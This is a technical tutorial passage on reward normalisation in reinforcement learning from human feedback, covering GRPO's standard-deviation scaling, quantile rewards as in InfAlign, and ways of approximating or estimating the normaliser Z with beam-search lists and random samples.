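A coarser correction normalises scores by task type instead of by prompt. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a method that normalises scores within each task domain, because score distributions differ between domains, and then selects low-scoring prompts for training. This keeps the differences between prompts in the same domain, both real and spurious.

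### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

Centring leaves the spread of each prompt's scores alone. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm that DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning, removes the spread as well:

A_i = (r_i − μ)/σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the G scores in the group. A_i is the advantage, the weight that response i gets in the training step. The idea of standardising per input is older. *RLPrompt* (2022), which used reinforcement learning to search for better prompts, converted rewards to standardised scores for each input because different inputs had different reward scales.

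The division needs no samples beyond the group, which often has 8 or 16 responses. But the group comes from the current policy, so the scale moves during training. A response that gets +1 early on may get −1 later, when the model's other responses have improved.

Most published analysis concerns rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If k of G answers are correct, σ = √(k(G − k))/G. With four of eight correct, σ is 0.5 and the advantages are +1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones. With one of eight correct, σ is 0.33, and the correct answer has an advantage of +2.65, compared with +0.875 from centring alone.

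Bay and Yearick prove that the size of a prompt's update is proportional to σ when scores are divided by σ, as in GRPO, and to σ² when they are only centred. The evenly split prompt therefore has 1.5 times the weight of the one-in-eight prompt under GRPO, and 2.3 times the weight under centring alone. Dividing by σ shifts training effort towards very hard and very easy prompts.

#### The criticism

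*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) treats this shift as a bias and proposes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves out the division. For large groups, centring alone maximises the average success rate p, while GRPO maximises the average of 2·arcsin(√p), so an extra percentage point of success counts 2.3 times as much on a prompt with a 5% success rate as on one with 50%. Bay and Yearick estimate that on Big-Math, a set of about 216,000 problems, the division raises extreme prompts' share of the training signal from 13.9% to 24.7%.

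If a model could learn to solve every problem, both objectives would have the same optimum. The bias matters mainly when training time is short or when progress on some prompts limits progress on others.

A second criticism is that the division doesn't correct the errors of small groups. Suppose a model solves a problem 5% of the time. With the true mean and standard deviation, a correct answer's advantage would be √(0.95/0.05), or 4.36. In a group of eight, it can't exceed 2.65, the value when only one answer is correct. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that, in general, the method undervalues correct answers on hard prompts and overvalues them on sufficiently easy ones.

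Larger groups help, but hard prompts need many samples. According to Bay and Yearick, a prompt with a 50% success rate needs a group of 11 to get 95% of the large-group update, while a prompt with a 5% success rate needs 69. A group of eight gets 93% of that update on the first prompt and 54% on the second. If the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, there is no update, with or without the division. This happens to 44% of groups of eight on Big-Math.

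Dividing by σ has another drawback when the scores come from a reward model. Like a temperature, σ multiplies β, but by a different amount for each prompt. The tax scores have a standard deviation of 1.80 and the limerick scores 0.22, so the KL penalty is about eight times weaker on the limerick prompt than on the tax prompt. This cancels out the smaller gaps between the limerick scores, so the optimal policy moves about equally far from the reference on both prompts, even if the differences between the limericks are mostly noise.

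#### The reply

In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) defend dividing by σ, arguing that it adjusts the step size automatically. They show that where σ is small, the success rate curves less as the model's parameters change, so the algorithm can safely take larger steps. Their convergence bound for GRPO is the bound for the method without division, multiplied by 2.5 times the average σ, which is an improvement whenever that average is below 0.4. The proof assumes that each question has exactly one correct response, that gradients are exact, and that training on one prompt doesn't affect any other.

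In experiments on mathematics problems, dividing by each prompt's standard deviation worked better than not dividing or dividing by one common value for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. At 7 billion parameters, the differences were no longer statistically significant. This supports the case for GRPO's speed and is consistent with the division changing the objective. The choice seems to matter less for larger models, although the experiments compared only two model sizes.

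Anyone comparing the two methods should retune the learning rate, because otherwise the experiment partly measures the size of the training steps. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that leaving out the division can shrink advantages by a factor of nearly three for groups of eight and up to ten for groups of 64 to 128.

Another method centres scores by prompt and rescales them all by the same amount. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) subtracts the mean score of each prompt's four responses, then divides by a standard deviation taken over the whole batch. Before training, it also standardises each reward model's scores using the initial model's responses to all the training prompts. This standardisation needs only one response per prompt. It makes different reward models comparable and preserves the difference between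 prompts with large score gaps and those with small ones.

### Replacing the score with its quantile

The quantile reward discards the original units completely. It is the share of reference responses to the same prompt that score no higher than the given response:

q(x, y) = P(r(x, y′) ≤ r(x, y)), with y′ drawn from π_ref.

A response's quantile q can be estimated as the fraction of K sampled reference responses that score below it. *InfAlign* counts ties as half, which matters when a reward model gives only a few distinct scores. Any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves q unchanged, including a shift, a change of unit or a nonlinear distortion of the scale. If there are no ties, the quantiles of the reference responses are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 on every prompt. Matrenok and colleagues point out that this makes values of β comparable across domains, and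 they use the uniform distribution to derive an exact normaliser.

The estimate is a proportion, so its standard error is √(q(1 − q)/K). For a true quantile of 0.9:

| Reference responses K | Standard error | Chance that the estimate is exactly 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.150 | 66% |
| 16 | 0.075 | 19% |
| 100 | 0.030 | less than 0.01% |

Halving the error takes four times as many samples. *InfAlign* also bounds the error for all possible responses to a prompt at once. With probability 1 − δ, no estimate is wrong by more than √(log(2/δ)/(2K)). At 95% confidence, this is 0.34 for K = 16 and 0.14 for K = 100. All responses to a prompt share the same reference sample, so sampling error can make two responses tie but never reverses their order.

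Ties are a serious problem among high-scoring responses, because every response that scores above the best reference sample gets a quantile of 1, however much better it is. With 16 reference samples, the best one lies at a true quantile of 16/17 (about 0.94) on average, so the estimate usually can't distinguish between responses in the top 6%. Optimisation pushes responses into this region. For example, the best of 16 fresh responses has a 50% chance of scoring above all 16 reference samples.

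Even so, small samples can be enough for training. Matrenok and colleagues used between 1 and 20 reference responses per prompt. With only one, the estimated quantile is either 0 or 1, but its expected value is still correct, and the noise partly averages out over many prompts. When the training responses came from the reference model itself, results improved steadily with more reference samples. When they came from a stronger model, one to three samples worked nearly as well as larger numbers. Matrenok and colleagues explain that the stronger model's responses mostly lie in the sparse upper tail, where extra samples add little precision.

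### InfAlign

*InfAlign*, from Google DeepMind and Google Research, builds a complete training method on quantiles. It first tests a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, using 100 reference responses for each of 10 random prompts and plotting each response's score against its rank among the 100. If scores worked as quantiles, the points would lie on the diagonal. On most prompts they are far from it, by an amount that varies from prompt to prompt.

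The paper concludes that reward models are typically miscalibrated. Its sample of ten prompts is small, but the result is unsurprising because Bradley-Terry training isn't designed to make scores equal ranks. Even a reward model with perfect preference probabilities would usually fail this test.

The method has three steps:

1. For each training prompt, draw K = 100 responses from the reference policy, score them, and use them to convert scores into estimated quantiles.
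2. Apply a transformation Φ to the quantile, chosen to suit the way people will use the finished model.
3. Run ordinary KL-regularised reinforcement learning with Φ(q) as the reward.

#### Choosing the transformation

The aim is to maximise a win rate minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. A response wins if it scores higher than a reference response. If the finished model will answer only once, the right reward is the response's quantile among reference responses, because that equals its chance of beating a random reference response.

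If the model will answer with the best of N draws, the goal is for its best of N to beat the reference policy's best of N. Quantiles make this manageable. The reference policy becomes a uniform distribution on [0, 1] for every prompt, so a single calculation covers all prompts, reward models and reference policies. Write f(u) for the trained policy's density at quantile u, and F(u) for the probability that one of its responses falls below u. Its best of N falls below u with probability F(u)^N, and the reference policy's best of N has density N·u^(N−1). The win rate is therefore

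W = 1 − N·∫₀¹ F(u)^N·u^(N−1) du.

The reward at u should equal the rate at which W rises when the policy puts slightly more probability there. Differentiating gives

Φ(u) = −N²·∫ᵤ¹ F(v)^(N−1)·v^(N−1) dv,

and KL-regularised reinforcement learning with this reward produces f(u) ∝ exp(Φ(u)/β). Each equation depends on the other, so the researchers solve them by going back and forth until both hold. Any optimum must satisfy both. For best-of-N the converse is also true, because the objective is concave in the policy and has no other stationary point.

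With N = 4, the first round starts from the reference policy, so F(v) = v and Φ(u) is (16/7)·u⁷ plus a constant. Relative to the worst response, the reward is 0.02 at the median, 1.09 at the 0.9 quantile and 2.29 at the top. Improving a response from poor to average adds almost no reward, because an average response rarely wins a contest between two sets of four.

In practice, *InfAlign* uses an exponential, e^(tu), and calculates that t = 5 is nearly optimal for best-of-2 and t = 10 for best-of-4. The exponential magnifies sampling error. At t = 10, a standard error of 0.03 in the quantile, from 100 samples, changes the reward by a factor of about 1.35. With 16 samples, the standard error is 0.075 and the factor is about 2.1. This is a good reason to use 100 samples here, even though other methods need only a few.

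#### Measured gains

The experiments used Google's PaLM-2 S language model for both the policy and the reward model. Compared with the best competing method at a similar KL divergence, the best-of-4 win rate rose by up to 3% on helpfulness and up to 8% on summarising Reddit posts. For harmlessness, the researchers assumed an attacker who draws four responses and picks the least safe one. With a transformation that penalises low quantiles most heavily, the win rate rose by up to 5%.

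Without a transformation, quantile rewards did better than the alternatives on single answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and about the same for summaries. A one-round version of GRPO with 100 samples per prompt matched quantile rewards on single answers but did worse on best-of-4.

The judge in all these tests was a larger reward model from the same family. It agreed with human preferences about 77% of the time, so a 3% gain under this judge could be smaller, or absent, with human judges.

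According to the paper, drawing and scoring the 100 responses takes about 29% of total training time if training is equivalent to 80 epochs (passes over the prompts). By the same arithmetic, the share would be about 80% for a run of 8 epochs.

### What ranks leave out

A quantile shows which response is better but not by how much. Suppose the reference scores on one prompt have a standard deviation of 1.8 and those on another 0.05, both roughly normal. Under Bradley-Terry, a response at the 0.9 quantile should beat the median response 91% of the time on the first prompt and 52% on the second, but its quantile reward is 0.9 on both. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy for the quantile reward has a KL divergence of 1.30 from the reference on each prompt, although favouring better responses on the second barely raises the original score.

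Even if the goal is only to win comparisons, the margin that quantiles ignore still matters. InfAlign's win rate counts a lead of 0.01 points as a certain win, whereas people would be split almost evenly between the two responses.

The loss of information also affects sums of quantiles. Suppose two answers to a request for a recipe are both safe, with helpfulness quantiles of 0.9 and 0.6. Their safety scores differ only by noise, but that noise gives them safety quantiles of 0.3 and 0.8. The less helpful answer then gets the higher total, 1.4 against 1.2. Quantiles prevent one reward model from dominating the sum because of its units, but they also give full weight to a reward model whose scores for the prompt differ only by noise.

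Thresholds on quantiles have the opposite problem to thresholds on raw scores. A rule that accepts only responses above the 0.9 quantile rejects 90% of the reference policy's responses to every prompt, even when all of them are fine, and accepts the top 10% even when all of them are harmful.

One safeguard that takes little extra computation is to store the standard deviation of the reference scores with the quantiles, and to drop or down-weight prompts where it is close to zero. Another is to average the predicted win probabilities, σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_j)), over the same reference responses instead of counting wins. The offset still cancels, and the result lies between 0 and 1. In the first table, the better tax answer and the limerick both had a quantile of 0.75, but their average win probabilities are 0.72 and 0.55. Responses that score above the best reference sample also keep different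 values. Averaging only works if the preference probabilities are well calibrated, and it loses the even spread of quantiles that InfAlign's calculations and the exact normaliser rely on.

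## Approximating the normaliser with beam search and other candidate lists

Putting scores on a common scale takes only a handful of reference responses per prompt, but the normaliser Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. One way to approximate it is to sum only the terms for a short list of candidates, usually found with beam search. The main experiments date from 2016 to 2022, and newer methods mostly avoid the sum. The errors from this approximation still matter because any method that uses only a few likely responses can make them.

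### Beam search

Beam search builds several responses in parallel and keeps only the most probable ones. With a beam width of k, it works as follows:

1. Compute the probability of every possible first token and keep the k most probable.
2. Extend each of the k partial responses by every token in the vocabulary. With k = 5 and 50,000 tokens, this gives 250,000 extensions.
3. Keep the k extensions with the highest total probability and discard the others.
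4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every response has ended or reached the maximum length.

*Conditional Poisson Stochastic Beam Search* (2021) defines beam search as a repeated choice of the top k candidates. Finding the most probable response with certainty can take time that grows exponentially with length, according to *Best-First Beam Search* (2020). Beam search is much faster, but it can discard the beginning of a response that would have turned out to be highly probable.

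Some versions of beam search also keep shorter candidates from earlier steps. In an example from the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a beam width of 2 and a maximum length of 3 give six candidates, two of each length. For a normaliser, only finished responses belong on the list, because the reward model scores complete responses and the probability of an unfinished one already includes the probabilities of all its continuations.

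Suppose our four responses A to D are each two tokens long. A and B share a first token with probability 0.8, and C and D share one with probability 0.2. A beam of width 3 keeps both first tokens, then keeps the three most probable complete responses, A (0.50), B (0.30) and C (0.15), and drops D (0.05). The table shows the sum over the list for each beam width, with its share of the true Z in brackets.

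| Beam width | List | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.50 (15%) | 0.50 (2%) | 0.50 (0.006%) |
| 2 | A, B | 1.32 (38%) | 2.72 (9%) | 16.9 (0.2%) |
| 3 | A, B, C | 2.42 (71%) | 10.9 (35%) | 464 (5%) |
| 4 | A, B, C, D | 3.43 (100%) | 31.1 (100%) | 8,602 (100%) |

At β = 0.25, the list without D misses 95% of Z. Beam search ranks responses by reference probability, whereas Z also weights them by exp(r/β). As β falls, more of Z comes from improbable responses with high rewards, which are the ones that beam search drops. (Some versions of beam search also use estimates of the reward of a partial response.)

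The error looks smaller on the scale of the rewards. Without D, β log Z is too low by 0.35 at β = 1, 0.52 at β = 0.5 and 0.73 at β = 0.25. As β goes to zero, the error approaches 1, the gap between the best reward on the list and the best reward overall.

### How far off the sum can be

Every term in the sum is positive, so leaving some out can only make it smaller. For any list B of distinct responses,

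Z_B(x) = Σ_{y in B} π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) ≤ Z(x).

The error has the same sign on every prompt, so averaging over prompts doesn't remove it. *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Boyd, Showalter and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about estimating the total probability of many possible futures, such as all the ways a sentence could end within the next K words. Beam search gives a lower bound on that total, so its estimate is biased.

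Their problem is easier than computing Z. *On the Efficient Marginalization of Probabilistic Sequence Models* (2024) proves that the error in such a sum is at most the total probability missing from the list, so a list with 95% coverage is off by at most 0.05. But in Z, each missing probability is multiplied by exp(r/β), which can be very large.

If the rewards have known limits, we can still bound the missing part. Suppose they lie between 0 and 1, and the listed responses have a total reference probability of m. The missing responses then have a total probability of 1 − m, and each of their factors exp(r/β) lies between 1 and exp(1/β). Therefore

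Z_B + (1 − m) ≤ Z ≤ Z_B + (1 − m)·exp(1/β).

This bracket takes almost no extra computation, because we already have the reference probability of each listed response.

Suppose β = 0.1, the list covers 2% of the reference probability, and every listed response has a reward of 0.8. Then Z_B is 0.02 × exp(8), or 59.6, and exp(1/β) is about 22,026. Z is therefore between roughly 61 and 21,600, so β log Z is between 0.41 and 1.00, and the target for a listed response, r − β log Z, is between −0.20 and 0.39. At the upper end of the target range, the tilted policy produces the listed responses 49 times as often as the reference policy does, and at the lower end about a seventh as often. We can't tell from the list where in this range the true target lies. Using Z_B in place of Z would make the listed responses 50 times as likely, giving them all the probability.

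The list would have to cover 88% of the reference probability for the top of this bracket to be at most twice the bottom. At β = 1, with the same rewards, 24% would be enough. When β is small, even high coverage can leave a wide bracket. The list A, B, C covers 95%, but if we know only that rewards lie between 0 and 3, the bracket at β = 0.25 runs from 464 to 8,602. The true value is at the top of the bracket because D, which the list omits, has the maximum reward.

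High coverage is unrealistic for long responses. If the likeliest token had a 70% chance at every step, the likeliest 100-token response would have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶, and a list of ten responses would cover at most ten times that. Boyd and colleagues propose a coverage-based beam search, which has no fixed beam width and instead keeps, at each step, the smallest set of partial sequences whose total probability exceeds a chosen level. This works when a few sequences have most of the probability, but for long open-ended text the set would usually grow exponentially with length. In their experiments, a hybrid of beam search and random sampling was more accurate than either alone.

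The upper end of the bracket also depends on a maximum reward, which raw Bradley-Terry scores don't have. *On the Uncomputability of Partition Functions In Energy-Based Sequence Models* (Lin and McCarthy, 2022) argues that if the scoring function is expressive enough, the normaliser can be impossible to compute or even approximate. Clipping rewards to a fixed range rules this out because the ends of the bracket then converge as coverage approaches 100%, though the candidate list needed for that coverage may still be far too long to use.

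### Turning the list into a training loss

Most language models are locally normalised, which means that they normalise their probabilities one token at a time. A globally normalised model gives each complete text a score s(x, y) and normalises once, over all texts:

p(y|x) = exp(s(x, y)) / Σ_{y′} exp(s(x, y′)).

The tilted policy has this form, with s = log π_ref + r/β. *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation* (2020) uses the same construction, multiplying a fixed language model by the exponential of a learned score.

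Training can't ignore the normaliser. *Statistical applications of contrastive learning* (2022) shows why with a normal distribution whose width σ is unknown. The log-likelihood has a data term that rises as σ grows and a normaliser term that falls. Without the normaliser term, the best fit would be an infinitely wide distribution. Similarly, a text model trained without a normaliser could improve its loss by raising every score.

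The usual loss for a correct answer y* is −log p(y*|x). Replacing the full sum with a candidate list gives

L_B = −s(x, y*) + log Σ_{y′ in B or y′ = y*} exp(s(x, y′)).

With k wrong candidates, this is the loss of a classifier that picks the correct answer out of k + 1 options. Its derivative with respect to a listed response's score is that response's share of the list's sum, with 1 subtracted if the response is the correct answer. The derivative is zero for an unlisted response. In this table, C is the correct answer, β = 1, and a positive number means that training lowers the score.

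| Response | Derivative with the full sum | Derivative with the list A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.146 | 0.206 |
| B | 0.238 | 0.336 |
| C (correct) | −0.677 | −0.543 |
| D | 0.293 | 0 |

D is the strongest competitor to C and should get the largest downward correction, but it gets none. Its score changes only as a side effect, because the network uses the same weights for all responses.

The list loss is 0.78, while the true loss is 1.13. Leaving out terms always makes the loss look smaller, and lowering this underestimate does not guarantee a lower true loss. If a training step raised D's score by 2, the list loss would stay at 0.78 while the true loss rose to 2.18. Evaluation has the same problem. *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) explains that computing a residual model's perplexity, a standard measure of how well it predicts text, requires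 an estimate of the normaliser. An estimate that is too low makes the model look better than it is.

A parser trained in this way has some protection because its beam search ranks candidates by the scores that training changes. If D's score rises far enough, the next search will probably put D on the list. A list drawn from a fixed reference policy lacks this protection because the rewards don't affect which responses the search finds.

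### Label bias and the parsing experiments

Interest in global normalisation came from label bias, a weakness of some locally normalised models. Suppose a tagger reads words from left to right and has to label "a b c" as A B C and "a b e" as A D E. The right label for "b" depends on the next word, so a locally normalised tagger that sees only the words so far has to split its probability between B and D. If it gives B 60%, then A D E can get at most 40%, even after the next word turns out to be "e". A globally normalised tagger can give the sequence A B E such a low score that A D E gets almost all the probability.

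*Globally Normalized Transition-Based Neural Networks* (Andor, Alberti and colleagues, 2016) uses this example to prove that globally normalised models can represent distributions that locally normalised ones can't when both have the same restricted view of the input. The Google team trained small feed-forward networks on part-of-speech tagging, dependency parsing (finding which word in a sentence depends on which) and sentence compression. They first trained each network with local normalisation, then continued training with a normaliser summed over the beam.

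Beam search sometimes discards the beginning of the correct answer. When that happened, the researchers stopped the search and took a training step on the partial sequences, with the correct beginning added to the list. This technique, called early updating, trains the model at the point where the search went wrong.

| Task and measure | Local, no beam | Local, with beam | Global, with beam |
|---|---|---|---|
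| Tagging, average accuracy | 97.29% | 97.30% | 97.47% |
| Parsing news text, correct links | 92.95% | 93.59% | 94.61% |
| Compression, exact matches | 30.51% | 31.19% | 35.16% |

The beam width was 8 for tagging and compression and 32 for parsing. The last two columns use the same widths, so the improvement comes from training, not a wider search. The difference was much larger when the parser could not look ahead in the sentence (93.60% against 81.35%), as expected from the label-bias argument.

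These results show that a truncated sum can be good enough for training. But a sentence usually has one correct parse and a limited number of plausible mistakes, so a beam of 32 may include most of the plausible parses. A request for a limerick has a vast number of good answers, and a beam of that size would miss most of them.

*Sequence-to-Sequence Learning as Beam-Search Optimization* (2016) uses a margin loss instead of the sum, penalising the model whenever the correct partial output fails to outscore the kth candidate by a set margin. Andor and colleagues tried a similar loss on their parser. When they trained the whole network, the summed loss gave 0.2 points higher accuracy and converged more than four times as fast. When they trained only the top layer, the two losses performed about equally.

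### Does global normalisation still help when the model sees the whole input?

Modern language models read the whole prompt before they write, so the proof about partial input does not apply to them. Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2019) argue in *An Empirical Investigation of Global and Local Normalization* that beam search creates a second kind of label bias. In a locally normalised model, the continuations of a bad partial response must have probabilities that sum to 1, so some of them still compete for places on the beam. A globally normalised model can give all the continuations low scores.

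Their training method doesn't estimate Z. Beam search makes discrete choices about which candidates to keep, and gradients can't pass through those choices. They used a technique from *A Continuous Relaxation of Beam Search for End-to-end Training* (2017), which replaces each choice with a weighted average of candidates that sharpens during training. This lets the model learn directly from errors in the search's output. For the global version, they left the scores unnormalised.

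The choice of starting model mattered a great deal. A German–English translation model scored 27.62 BLEU (a measure of overlap with human translations) with its normal probabilities, but only 4.30 when beam search used its unnormalised scores. The researchers therefore trained another model with a penalty that kept each step's log normaliser close to zero, then applied the new method to both models.

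| Translation model | Ordinary start | Start with normalisers near 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before search-aware training | 27.62 | 26.63 |
| Local, after | 29.28 | 27.71 |
| Global, after | 26.24 | 29.27 |

Goyal and colleagues conclude that global normalisation is more effective when the search is inexact and the output space is large. The right-hand column supports this, but the best local and global models are almost equal, at 29.28 and 29.27. On a second task, labelling words with detailed grammatical categories, the best global model did better (85.5% against 83.9%) when the models could read only from left to right, but the two were again about equal when both could read the whole sentence. Global normalisation seems most useful for models that can't see the whole input, whereas a chatbot can see the whole prompt it is answering.

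### Open-ended text

Wang, Liu and Liu (2020), in *Investigating Label Bias in Beam Search for Open-ended Text Generation*, applied the truncated sum to conversation. They suspected that label bias was why beam search tended to produce bland replies such as "What do you do for a living?". They trained a model on more than 10 million turns of Reddit dialogue, then on 123,000 turns of a cleaner dataset. The final stage combined the ordinary token-by-token loss with a list loss over six beam-search replies and the human reply. A reply's score was the average of its unnormalised token scores.

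Two annotators rated 200 replies from each model on a scale from 0 to 2. The average score for specificity and sensibleness rose from 0.71 to 1.15, compared with 1.53 for human replies. The share of distinct word pairs rose from 5.9% to 12.5%, compared with 28.9% for humans. Perplexity, where lower is better, rose only slightly, from 19.69 to 20.16.

The researchers also tested texts that were not on the list. They mixed each human reply with 50 generic sentences chosen without regard to the conversation and ranked all 51 by the model's score. The human reply came 44.7th on average with ordinary training and 35.1th with the list loss. A random order would put it about 26th, so even with the list loss the model still scored the generic sentences above the human reply more often than not.

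Wang and colleagues describe their estimate as a strict lower bound that is probably very loose, and suggest that this looseness may be a major reason the model still favoured generic text. That explanation is consistent with the zero derivative for unlisted responses. But they didn't vary the list's length, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a poor normaliser from other causes.

### From sums to rankings

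Two years later, Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Sequence likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*, kept the candidate lists but dropped the sum from their recommended method. Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) adds a stage after fine-tuning:

1. Generate several candidates for each training input, usually with beam search.
2. Measure how similar each candidate is to the human-written answer, using the model's own internal representations.
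3. Train the model to give the more similar candidate in each pair a higher log-probability, by at least a fixed margin.
4. Add a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model.

"Calibration" here means that a model's probabilities should rank texts by quality, which differs from all the uses described earlier. The language model remains locally normalised, so it needs no normaliser over complete texts.

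The researchers compared four losses on four summarisation datasets, using a model with 500 million parameters. One loss normalised over the list by dividing each candidate's probability by the total for all the candidates, and maximised the average similarity. It improved the summaries' overlap with human ones by 3.47% over fine-tuning alone, compared with 4.27% for pairwise ranking and 3.49% and 3.63% for the other two losses. The differences are modest, and the list-normalised loss had no margin to tune, so this is weak evidence against normalising over a list. The results do show that most of the gain did not require the normaliser.

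With SLiC, output quality also kept improving as the beam widened to 20 candidates, the most the researchers tested, although the gains were small after about 10. Models without SLiC got worse once the number of candidates passed an optimum. A 2-billion-parameter SLiC model improved on ordinary fine-tuning on all eight tasks tested.

Comparing responses has since become the standard way to avoid computing the normaliser. Matrenok and colleagues explain that methods for fitting the tilted policy usually compare two responses to the same prompt, which cancels Z exactly. One of these methods, REBEL, fits the difference between two log-ratios to the difference between two rewards. Work on choosing responses at generation time tends to use random samples instead of beams. For example, *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) treats the task as approximating the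 tilted policy from samples of the base policy and their rewards.

### Choosing a candidate list

Standard beam search tends to cover the most probability for a given list length, but its responses are often near-copies of each other. Near-copies probably have similar rewards, so they are little help in estimating the rest of the sum. Diverse beam search divides the beam into groups and penalises each group for resembling the others, which usually covers less probability but a wider range of replies. Any list of distinct responses still gives a lower bound on the normaliser. Duplicates need to be removed because counting a response twice can break that bound.

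The choice of candidate list has made little difference to training. Wang and colleagues got slightly better perplexity with diverse beams than with standard ones (20.16 against 20.72), and slightly more varied text. Zhao and colleagues gained most from standard beams (3.70%), followed by random samples restricted to likely tokens (3.51%) and diverse beams (3.26%). Neither group measured the error in a normaliser. For small β, a list that includes some less probable, high-reward responses should do better, as D shows.

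Another option is a top-k list, which keeps the k largest terms from a bigger pool of scored responses. Ranking by π_ref·exp(r/β) instead of by probability would put C and D at the top of our list at β = 1, and together they make up 62% of Z, compared with 38% for A and B. A shorter list saves memory during training, but there is no reason to shorten it when estimating Z, because once we have scored the whole pool we can sum every term.

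The correct answer should always be on the candidate list during training. If C is correct but the denominator includes only A and B, the computed probability of C can exceed 1, and training can lower the loss without limit by raising C's score. With C in the denominator, the loss can't fall below zero.

Noise-contrastive estimation (NCE) replaces the sum with a different classification task. It trains the model to distinguish real texts from samples of a known "noise" distribution. If the noise comes from the reference policy and there are equal numbers of each kind, the best possible classifier's log-odds that a text is real are log(p_real(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), a log-ratio between two normalised distributions. If the real texts came from our tilted policy at β = 1, D would make up 29.3% of them and 5% of the noise. The log-odds for D would be log(0.293/0.05) = 1.77, which is the target r −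 β log Z, obtained without computing Z.

However, NCE needs texts from the target distribution. Human-written text provides them if the aim is to model human writing, and *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation* uses NCE this way. For a reward model, the target is the tilted policy. No samples from it are available, and drawing them is the original problem. NCE can also be hard to train. Goyal and colleagues report that their attempts were unstable and gave worse models, while Wang and colleagues expected its gradients to be unbiased but noisy and left it for future work.

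### Signs that the list is too short

The simplest check is to compute β log Z_B at increasing beam widths, say 5, 10, 20 and 40, and see whether it keeps rising. A wider beam doesn't always find everything a narrower one did, so each new list should include all the earlier ones. If doubling the list doubles Z_B, the estimate rises by β log 2, or 0.07 at β = 0.1. Rises that stay near this size mean that the list covers only a small part of the sum. In our example at β = 0.25, the estimate rises by 0.88, 0.83 and 0.73 as the width goes from 1 to 4, with little sign of levelling off. A plateau is less informative than a rise, because the wider beams may only be adding new wordings of the same reply.

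A second check uses the fact that β log Z can't be lower than the average reward under the reference policy, which can be estimated by drawing and scoring 20 or so random responses. For the four responses, this average is 0.75. At β = 1, the lists of width 1 and 2 give estimates of −0.69 and 0.27 for β log Z, so both lists are clearly too short. The list of width 3 gives 0.89 and passes the check, although its estimate is still 0.35 below the true value.

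If the rewards have known limits, the estimate should come with the list's coverage m and the bracket. If the bracket is too wide to show whether a listed response should become more or less likely, as in the example with 2% coverage, the list can't supply training targets.

During training, a list loss close to zero can simply mean that the candidates have become too easy to reject. Generating a new list with the current model tests for this. Wang and colleagues' ranking test is also easy to adapt, by mixing the correct answer with plausible texts that were never on the list and checking how often the model scores the correct answer highest.

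## Estimating the normaliser from random samples

A candidate list leaves out every response that the search did not find. Random sampling doesn't need a list, because Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over responses from the reference policy, and we can estimate an average from a sample:

1. Draw n responses from the reference policy and score them, giving r₁ to rₙ.
2. Average the exponentials: Ẑ = (1/n)·Σ_i exp(r_i/β).
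3. Take the logarithm. Multiplying it by β puts the estimate on the scale of the rewards.

Duplicates stay in the average, unlike in a beam-search list, because how often a response is sampled reflects its probability. The exponentials can overflow. For example, at β = 0.1 a score of 9 gives exp(90), which is too large for a 32-bit float. The usual fix is to subtract the largest score, m, from every score before exponentiating, and compute log Ẑ as m/β + log[(1/n)·Σ_i exp((r_i − m)/β)].

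The samples must come from the reference policy at temperature 1, without top-p truncation (a common setting that drops unlikely tokens). *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that truncated samples estimate the normaliser of a different distribution, so drawing more of them doesn't remove the error. If truncation ruled out response D in our example, log Ẑ would settle at 0.94 instead of 1.23. If it mostly ruled out low-scoring responses, the estimate would be too high.

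### Why the logarithm is too low on average

Each term exp(r_i/β) has expected value Z, so the average of n terms, Ẑ, is an unbiased estimate of Z for any n, even n = 1.

Even when a random Ẑ is an unbiased estimate of Z, log Ẑ underestimates log Z on average, because the logarithm curves downwards. Suppose Z is 10 and Ẑ is equally likely to be 5 or 15. The average of log 5 and log 15 is 2.16, but log 10 is 2.30. In general, E[log Ẑ] ≤ log Z by Jensen's inequality.

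To find the size of the bias, write Ẑ = Z(1 + δ). The relative error δ has mean zero and variance v/n, where v is the variance of exp(r/β) divided by Z². Since log(1 + δ) is about δ − δ²/2 when δ is small,

E[log Ẑ] ≈ log Z − v/(2n).

Doubling n halves the bias but divides the standard deviation, √(v/n), by only 1.4. For the four responses at β = 1, v is 1.64. With 16 samples, log Ẑ is too low by 0.05 on average and has a standard deviation of 0.32. The noise is much larger than the bias on any one prompt, but averaging over many prompts reduces only the noise.

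The approximation is poor when n is very small. With one sample, log Ẑ is r/β, so its average is 0.75 and the shortfall is 0.48, whereas the formula gives 0.82. With two samples, the shortfall is 0.31.

Cheng and colleagues prove a bound that holds for every n. If exp(r/β) is never below a, then

0 ≤ log Z − E[log Ẑ] ≤ Var[exp(r/β)]/(2na²).

This confirms that the bias shrinks at least as fast as 1/n, but the bound is very loose because it has a² where the approximation has Z². With the settings in their experiments (rewards between 0 and 1, β = 0.2 and n = 24), the bound can be as high as 113, although log Z can't exceed 5. For a problem that the model solves 5% of the time, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, the actual shortfall is 0.47 and the bound is 21.5.

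### Normally distributed rewards

Suppose the reference rewards for a prompt follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Then log Z = 1/(2β²) and the relative variance of Ẑ is (exp(1/β²) − 1)/n. Because Ẑ can't exceed its largest term, log Ẑ can't exceed the largest sampled reward divided by β. The largest of 16 such rewards is 1.77 on average, and dividing this by β gives the ceilings in the third column.

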